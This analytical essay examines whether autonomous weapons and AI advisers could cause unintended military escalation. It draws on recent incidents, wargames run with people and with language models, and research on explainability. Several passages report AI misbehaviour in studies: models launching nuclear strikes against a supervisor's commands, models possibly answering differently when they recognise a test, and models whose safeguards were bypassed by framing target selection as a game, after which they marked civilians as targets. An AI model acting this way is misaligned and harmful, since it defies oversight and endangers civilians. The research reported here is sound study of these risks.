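Ukraine provides the best evidence of why militaries adopt autonomous weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

The war has produced much less evidence about escalation. There is no sign that the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia changed what either side was prepared to do.

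Escalation is easier to look for at the borders of countries that are not fighting. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate. Poland called for consultations with its allies, and no exchange of fire with Russia followed. As far as is publicly known, the drones followed routes that people had set and did not pick targets. The incident shows that jamming can make a drone's course hard to interpret even when the drone makes no decisions itself.

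### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Friendly fire has brought down at least four American fighters since the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived.

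The Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdown of US F-15s may have been an ordinary human error, although the phrase "air defenses" invites a comparison with Patriot in 2003. People who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said at least one crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18 is believed to be responsible. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that three Iranian pilots claim their raid caused the confusion. There is no public evidence that AI contributed.

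The fourth loss is more relevant to escalation. An F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected safely. The Pentagon initially thought an Iranian missile was a likely cause, according to a Washington Post report described by Stephen in *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* An Iranian news agency claimed the country's air defences had shot it down, then withdrew the claim. Two days after the crash, Central Command said its preliminary assessment pointed to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*.

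For a while, an American mistake looked like an enemy attack, and an Iranian outlet was taking credit for it. Large-scale fighting had died down by then, so the conflict could have got worse. If the United States had retaliated on its first suspicion, it would have escalated in response to its own error. Central Command has not said whether or how software contributed to the mistaken targeting.

### The school at Minab

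On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It was the war's worst known targeting error. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

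The error began years before anyone used AI on the target. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

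Before the war, Central Command staff entered the site and other possible targets into Maven, the decision-support system. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Such lists had once taken staff hours to prepare, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school.

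Maven's contribution is still unclear. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a somewhat different account from CNN, whose sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them to save time.

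These accounts could both be true, since they may concern different software or different people, but they point to different failures. If staff wrongly assumed that the software would catch stale data, they needed to understand its limits better. If they saw the warnings and went ahead, a clearer display would not have prevented the strike. The Pentagon's report might settle this, but *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported in October that officials intended to delay its release, while Congress considered forcing them to publish it.

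People approved the target and sent the Tomahawks to it, so no autonomous weapon chose the school. The strike also cannot show whether such an error would start a war, because the United States had deliberately begun this one that same day.

A better test came in 1999, long before Maven, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The US government blamed outdated maps and databases, but China rejected that explanation. The bombing set off protests in China and a serious diplomatic crisis, but China did not respond militarily. Repeating that mistake in 2026 would not have required AI, but AI could lead a military to make more such mistakes in a day.

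### What is missing from the record

No publicly documented case shows an autonomous weapon causing escalation between states, but past accidents show parts of how it could happen. The Patriot shootdowns show that largely automatic weapons can lead their crews to kill the wrong people, and the Vincennes shootdown shows that a rival may take an accident for a deliberate attack. Nobody has documented an incident in which an autonomous weapon led to the wrong people being killed, a rival took it for a deliberate attack, and a military response followed.

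Secrecy makes this absence hard to interpret. The public hears about an incident when it leaves wreckage or a dead civilian, or when a rival has a reason to announce it. A drone that locked on to the wrong ship and lost it again would probably leave only a classified log. An unnamed American official said that near misses involving friendly fire are common around the Strait of Hormuz, according to International Business Times UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Several nuclear false alarms did become public years later, but they involved warning systems rather than weapons that choose targets.

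The better-documented systems, Patriot and Aegis, are also old. They rely mainly on radar and rules written by engineers, while newer drones may recognise targets with neural networks trained on images, so error rates from 2003 are a poor guide to how the drones will perform. Crowded, confusing surroundings are probably difficult for both. Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work in settings such as high altitude, because the sky is orderly and ground combat is not. However, the air over Iraq in 2003 was too disorderly for Patriot.

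Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes his own error in Afghanistan in 2009, when his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire that wounded two American soldiers. To learn whether autonomy makes such errors more common, researchers would need to compare how often people and machines make them in similar situations, but militaries do not publish the necessary figures.

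No autonomous weapon is publicly known to have wrongly attacked a rival's forces during a crisis, and even ten such attacks without escalation would prove little. If each attack had a 26% chance of causing escalation, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the ten did (0.74^10).

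## What do war games with people and with AI models show?

War games let researchers study how a government might react to a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon without waiting for one to happen. Players take the parts of leaders or military staff and respond to an invented conflict under agreed rules. The players used to be people, but in recent years researchers have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost.

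War games can suggest how military officers would respond to machines or what language models would recommend, depending on which of them plays. The models' recommendations matter only to the extent that governments ask for them.

### RAND's game in East Asia

The game closest to the theories of unintended escalation is one RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players fought a future conflict in which China faced the United States and its allies, and all had large numbers of autonomous and uncrewed systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has published a summary of the moves.

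China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their warships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

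China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade failed, and the Americans could not see its purpose. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died by this point, but the allies lost patience and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

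RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The summary of the moves fits at least as well with two other explanations, both of them mistakes that slower machines would not have prevented. The Americans misread the destroyer because a machine had chosen its mission for reasons they could not reconstruct. China may also have thought of uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets and misjudged how its opponents would see their loss.

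The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This works only if the other side can tell which setting a weapon is on, which is hard to do from the outside.

RAND concluded more generally that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, which was roughly China's position in the game. Japan and the United States had the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. A general could therefore read the same game as an argument for delegating more to machines.

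This was a single game, and neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale when RAND ran it. The machines therefore presumably behaved as the people involved expected them to. The game shows one way a crisis could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg's games, which found that players retaliate less for a lost drone, were smaller in scope and better controlled. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbour Dakastan, a US ally. A Katunian missile had brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an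 MC-12, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. One of the drone teams moved its flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and planned to escort future drones with fighters. The three teams that lost a crew wanted to destroy Katunia's ability to repeat the attack, and two of them also wanted to punish it. Two of the three recommended retaliation despite voicing concern that it might escalate.

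Lin-Greenberg says that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the random assignment allows a rough check. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes either way, the chance that those were the three teams assigned crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the result.

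Real events sometimes follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says they create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". His war games support the claim about escalation but cannot support the one about frequency, because every game started with the aircraft already in the air, so no team had to decide whether to send it.

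### Why the two games point in different directions

Most of the disagreement between Lin-Greenberg's games and RAND's comes from who was making the decisions. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people flew the drone by remote control, and the players had half an hour to think about its loss. RAND also found this arrangement safest. Its own game went wrong after one side had handed many of its decisions to machines.

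RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's do conflict over how strongly players respond to losing machines. In RAND's game, the allies had lost only machines when they killed a submarine crew. This fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that repeated attacks on drones will bring stronger responses, especially from a state that is running out of them. His teams faced one shootdown and had no live opponent, whereas RAND's players faced a series of attacks from live opponents. Restraint over drone losses probably fades as attacks continue, but one game isn't enough to show how quickly.

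A larger gap is that neither RAND nor Lin-Greenberg tested whether teams respond differently when a deadly attack is blamed on a drone's software than when a pilot carries it out. Such a software mistake is the one people fear most, but in Lin-Greenberg's games the drone was always the target. A closer test would tell one team that a Katunian drone had killed four Americans and that Katunia was blaming its software, and tell another team that a Katunian pilot had killed them.

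In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games as a randomised trial to examine how uncertainty about a rival's level of military AI affected players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this uncertainty had no observable effect on their strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power whatever they believed about the rival. This counts against the idea that AI in a rival's forces is alarming in itself, though the players may not have known what to make of it.

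Other experts have worried about the more mundane risk of collisions. After running a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, CNAS urged Washington in its report to take the lead on rules to stop American and Chinese uncrewed craft from hitting each other in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

### Language models take over the players' seats

An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls the output of war games "fundamentally, human data". Players bring habits from their careers and institutions, and how they reach a decision is often more informative than the decision itself. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about such people but has no career at stake, so its choices are mainly evidence about the model.

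*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) started most of the current argument. In each run, copies of one language model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, such as opening peace talks, building up its forces or launching a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). Every action had a score, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear attack.

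All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated the crisis over the 14 days. They tended towards arms races, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. GPT-4-Base performed worst. It was the only model without the usual later training, which uses human ratings to steer a model towards preferred answers. No sensible company would offer that version to a defence ministry, so its results are better evidence of the value of that training than of the risk in practice.

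In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, recounts that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices. Still, the models' and experts' answers overlapped a good deal. The models did much worse at imitating particular people, because details about the players' backgrounds did not change the simulated players' behaviour as they should have.

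Advice from a model can also differ from human advice without being more warlike. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), AI advisers addressed nearly every aspect of the crisis on each turn, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human advisers made a few large decisions about the issues they considered most pressing. A president short of time might well prefer the human approach, even if the AI advisers miss less.

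### Payne's nuclear crises

The 2024 models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only descriptions in words.

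In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than an enemy's cities. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model ever chose one.

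GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed, but the change is too large to ignore. Testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem almost too timid.

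The experiment's rule about accidents bears most directly on unintended escalation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The side responsible learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and produced two of the three strategic wars, while Gemini started the third deliberately. Before the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets in the other.

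Because Payne set the accident rate, the games don't show how often real accidents happen. They do illustrate why an accident is much worse in some crises than in others. A player that has escalated to within a few steps of all-out war is relying on nothing going wrong. Some models also tried to exploit their own accidents, a reaction that the theories tend to leave out. They reasoned that the opponent would now think them reckless and might give way.

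The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright, so making a concession usually meant losing ground. Payne finds the complete absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but a sensible human player who wanted to win might not have made many either. He had no people play the game, so this can't be checked.

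*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. League and Dawson say nobody yet knows what causes such escalation, and that researchers should find out.

### Making a model less aggressive

Users may be able to make a model escalate less by changing its settings or instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning Rivera and colleagues' game from its neutral starting situation, ten times for each change. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, reasoning that a method that worked on it would probably work on better models.

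One change was to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The lower the temperature, the more often the model picks the most likely word. The average escalation score per country fell from 6.37 at the normal temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01, a total drop of 48%.

They also added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write a private plan that balanced its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28%. Asking it to write down its thoughts on de-escalation reduced the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, down from about six in the ten unmodified games.

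Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are good evidence that a careful user can make a model less likely to escalate, but weaker evidence that escalation will be unlikely in real use.

The countries still escalated under every treatment, but less. The scoring also ignored whether a country achieved its aims, so one that gave its opponents everything they wanted would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge this and add that some escalation is desirable. A low temperature mostly removes unusual answers, which helps if the problem is a model's occasional wild choices. But if a model's most likely answer is to attack, a low temperature would make it recommend attacking more consistently.

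A larger problem is that instructions can make models either more or less likely to escalate. An officer in a hurry might give a model a deadline without thinking of it as a risk. Jensen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a nuclear threat or attack 8.3 percentage points more often when given two extra sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, while the other five models showed no significant increase.

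Models may also ignore instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike in violation of its supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Prompts can make a model's advice more cautious, but they can't be relied on to prevent a strike.

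### One model, three very different results

Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 tests. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model selected the use of nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and the threat to use them in 8% to 22%.

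*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, a researcher at the Sorbonne and the French institute Inria, reports almost the reverse. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent varied how badly Alpha was doing and the language of the prompt, with 30 runs for each combination. Five models launched in most runs of every version, even when Alpha was about to win anyway.

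GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test, in 64% of its games in Payne's study, and in at least 93% of its runs under every condition in Touchent's test.

Game length explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98^16). Payne's accident rule may add a little more. The rest of the difference must come mainly from what the researchers asked. Jensen and colleagues offered a peaceful option with no penalty, Payne rewarded whoever escalated further, and Touchent designed the game so that launching was the winning move.

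The lowest figure is not necessarily the most accurate, because a model may recognise a question about nuclear war as a test of its behaviour and give a polite answer. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. This produces answers, but a model that refuses the direct question and launches in the game may do so only because it is a game. Human players also do this to some extent, and Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes may make them more willing to take risks.

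These numbers show that no single figure describes how likely a model is to escalate. A defence ministry that wanted to use one would have to test it with the ministry's own instructions, data and list of options, as Jensen and colleagues also recommend.

### Names, languages and repeated questions

A model's advice can change even when the strategic problem stays the same. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked a model only once would not see this inconsistency.

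Language matters as well. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, where it often brought up the moral cost unprompted. An English prompt with an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93%. The same English prompt with an instruction to reason in Japanese brought it to 37%. (Models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too, so a translator is not a general remedy.)

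Country names affect models' answers more than most early experiments allowed for. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the eight models chose nuclear threats or attacks in an average of 31% of their answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may reflect real countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes mentioned, rather than bias. But in an earlier benchmark by the same lead author, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark covered foreign policy in general, so findings about which countries make models aggressive may not carry over from one set of questions to another.

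*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal test from November with more recent models. In the scenario, a country can save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never attacked in 32 tries when the enemy civilians were American. It attacked 27 times when they were Iranian and 21 times when they came from an invented country. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way, and the four models from other companies attacked most of the time whoever the victims were. This is one blogger's experiment with one scenario, but it gives good reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in a fictional country such as Dakastan would predict its advice about Iran.

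AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that studies like Payne's examine a situation that will not arise, because governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, but he is more interested in models that help people choose targets or judge how an enemy will react, and the objection does not apply to those uses. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues for using AI simulations, since strategists who refused them would have narrower evidence and smaller samples. More runs would help with rare events, but they would not make up for a badly designed game, however precise the results.

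### From a model's advice to a weapon's software

None of these experiments with language models tested the image recognition that guides drones like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia. That software does not assess threats or take a crisis into account, so a deadline cannot make it more aggressive, nor can 50 words about de-escalation make it less so.

The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to decision-support systems, where a model's advice could affect which targets people choose or how they interpret an enemy's move. But they leave out the people who would receive the advice and might reject it. Separate experiments on trust have measured whether people reject bad advice from machines.

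The distinction between advice and targeting may blur. RBC-Ukraine's *Достаточно назвать боевые действия игрой* ("It is enough to call the fighting a game") reported in November 2026 on tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals combined simulations with real satellite and drone images from Ukraine and Iran to see whether models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others would pick out targets without a direct order to attack. The models regularly did so, and their choices included civilians and surrendering soldiers. When a model's safeguards blocked a request, calling the scenario a game was enough to get round them.

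Claude Opus 5.5 marked a real Iranian school, evidently the one at Minab, as a potential target in 69% of ordinary tests, and in 72% when Vals presented the task as a game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was preparing further safeguards. Such models are currently too slow and need too much computing power to run aboard a drone, but someone could use them on the ground to label hours of combat video, then train a drone's targeting software on the labels.

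## What can transparency tools tell operators and investigators?

Transparency tools could limit unintended escalation by helping people prevent a wrongful attack, or show soon after one that it was a mistake. How useful each tool is depends largely on how much time people have to use it, as the invented case below illustrates.

Suppose a drone patrols a desert border between two hostile states that are not at war. Its commander has authorised it to attack mobile missile launchers that enter a buffer zone. Its image-recognition network was trained mainly on pictures of vehicles in woodland. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The drone misclassifies an army water lorry, which has a long cylindrical tank, as a launcher. A soldier supervising the drone has eight seconds to stop the attack. If the soldier does nothing, the lorry's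 crew will die, and their government may think the attack was deliberate.

### What the operator's screen can show

The simplest tool is a confidence figure. The network gives the image a score for every type of vehicle it was trained to identify, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual method raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a launcher scores 6, a tank 2 and an armoured car 1, the launcher gets about 98%.

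Scores of −4, −8 and −9 would also give the launcher 98%, because the percentage depends only on the gaps between the scores. The network can therefore give one type a probability near 100% even when the object looks like nothing in its training data, as long as the object looks even less like the other types. This network has no category for water lorries, so any type it assigns to one will be wrong.

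Confidence figures are still useful. If an object resembles two types the network was trained to recognise, a figure of 55% gives the operator a good reason to hold fire. Developers can check in trials whether the network is right about 98% of the time when it reports 98%, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. In a desert unlike the trial sites, a figure of 98% may be wrong, and the operator has no reason to doubt it.

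A heat map shows which parts of the image drove the result. It can be made by covering the image one patch at a time and recording how far the network's score for "launcher" falls. Covering the cylinder lowers the score a lot and covering the sand barely changes it, so the map colours the cylinder red. If it had coloured the sky red instead, the soldier would know that something was wrong. A person looking for a launcher would look at the cylinder too, so the map will probably reassure the soldier, but it shows only where the decisive pixels are, not what the network detected there.

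The display could also give a reason in words, such as "long launch tube on a wheeled chassis", which would sound even more convincing but would be false.

### Why an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed. Many methods don't guarantee this, because separate software produces the explanation. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes one such method, model induction, which experiments with a finished network to build a simpler model that approximates it. The simpler model might match the network's output on 95% of test images and still misdescribe the network on the other 5%, which are likely to include the unusual images for which people most need an explanation.

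A language model used to explain another program's answer has a similar problem. It can give the reason a person would have given, whether or not that reason affected the program's answer.

AI systems sometimes act without the kind of reason people expect. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a program the researchers trained to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes turning into a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on otherwise", but their software could not produce sensible ones. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the program's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies, so an observer's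 plausible explanation of its dodging could have been wrong.

Their experiment is also a good way to check whether an explanation is faithful. An engineer can change whatever the explanation mentions and see whether the decision changes. If the network still reports a launcher after the cylinder is edited out of the picture, the explanation that cited a launch tube was false. An engineer can run this test before the drone is deployed or after an incident, but eight seconds is too short to run it.

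Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking people how good it seems. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heat maps on whether they gave enough information and whether they made the classification trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, and an unfaithful map can be very convincing. Faithfulness can be measured technically, but researchers define it in different terms and measure it in different ways, as Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow complained in a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*.

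### Do explanations improve decisions?

The largest military effort to answer this question was the Explainable AI programme, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as creating AI systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust", meaning that they rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The research teams worked on tools for analysts who receive recommendations and for operators of autonomous systems, and about 12,700 people took part in their studies.

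One tool, Guided Zoom, compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network had learned from in training, and corrected some wrong answers without needing a person to interpret anything. On a set of aircraft images, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%.

Turek reports that users preferred systems that provided explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

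Druce and colleagues' later work for the programme is one of the successes. They had people play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand one of two groups of soldiers to an AI helper, which was good in some situations and bad in others. After studying explanations of the helper's past moves, players predicted its performance better and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations.

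Explanations can help with images too. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which non-experts had to tell apart five similar kinds of seagull. Visual explanations raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. This is encouraging for people who must distinguish military launchers from ordinary lorries, but the researchers found it "quite difficult" to improve human performance in general.

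More recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on whether people can check the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants solved 37% alone and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding a heat map or a written explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but raised participants' confidence.

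Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 people on verbal logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model scored 72.5%. Participants caught 47.5% of the AI's errors with the explanation and 27.5% without it, probably because a reader can check a written argument against the question, step by step. The soldier can't check a sentence about a launch tube this way, because the only evidence is the same poor image.

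Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, led by the US Army's research laboratory, in which 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. All saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive. None of the styles improved accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, especially a neutral one, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

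This is hard to reconcile with one of Turek's findings, that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The difference may come from the kind of explanation. One that shows the AI relied on odd evidence, such as a red patch of sky, gives the user a reason to object, while a paragraph arguing for the AI's answer mostly gives reasons to agree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. The paper also proposes offering supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. That makes sense if the doubt is misplaced, but a soldier who rightly doubted that the lorry was a launcher would get an argument for letting the attack go ahead.

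A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describes a case where individual explanations did not do significantly better than simply showing the AI's confidence. Explanations seem most useful for learning in advance how a system tends to behave, and for checking its reasoning when there is time and independent evidence, but neither situation applies in the eight seconds before a strike.

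### Too little time to read

People read roughly four words a second, so a 60-word explanation would take about 15 seconds, nearly twice as long as the soldier has. The soldier also has to look at the lorry, decide and press a button. Druce and colleagues ruled out explaining their StarCraft helper's moves in real time, because it was too complex, and used the explanations for training after each game instead.

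An AI's answer can override a person's judgement even faster than an explanation can. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a study with a co-author from Britain's defence laboratory, 17 people watched a simulated drone flight. When an object appeared, a marker turned red if an AI judged it a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to make their own choice. They were right 87% of the time when a fast AI gave correct advice, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when its advice was wrong. When a slower AI gave wrong advice after they had formed a first impression, they were right 61% of the time.

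A display that made operators judge the target before showing the software's answer might therefore catch more mistakes, though it would add a second or so. The slower AI was also more accurate overall, which may account for some of the difference. Adding more supervisors has limited benefit. When Baker and colleagues combined people's answers into simulated teams of eight, teams misled by the fast AI were right only 74% of the time, because the same wrong cue had led many members to the same wrong answer. Teams using the slower AI were always right.

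Trained soldiers may do better than volunteers in a laboratory. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task and let them revise their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, than members of the public who did the same task. Kahn and colleagues could not prove that training was the reason. The cadets were also answering a survey, without the threat of an imminent missile or drone strike.

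More troublingly, people make more errors of this kind with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies, according to an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite. If the drone had been right 500 times in a row, the soldier would be less likely to notice its mistake about the lorry.

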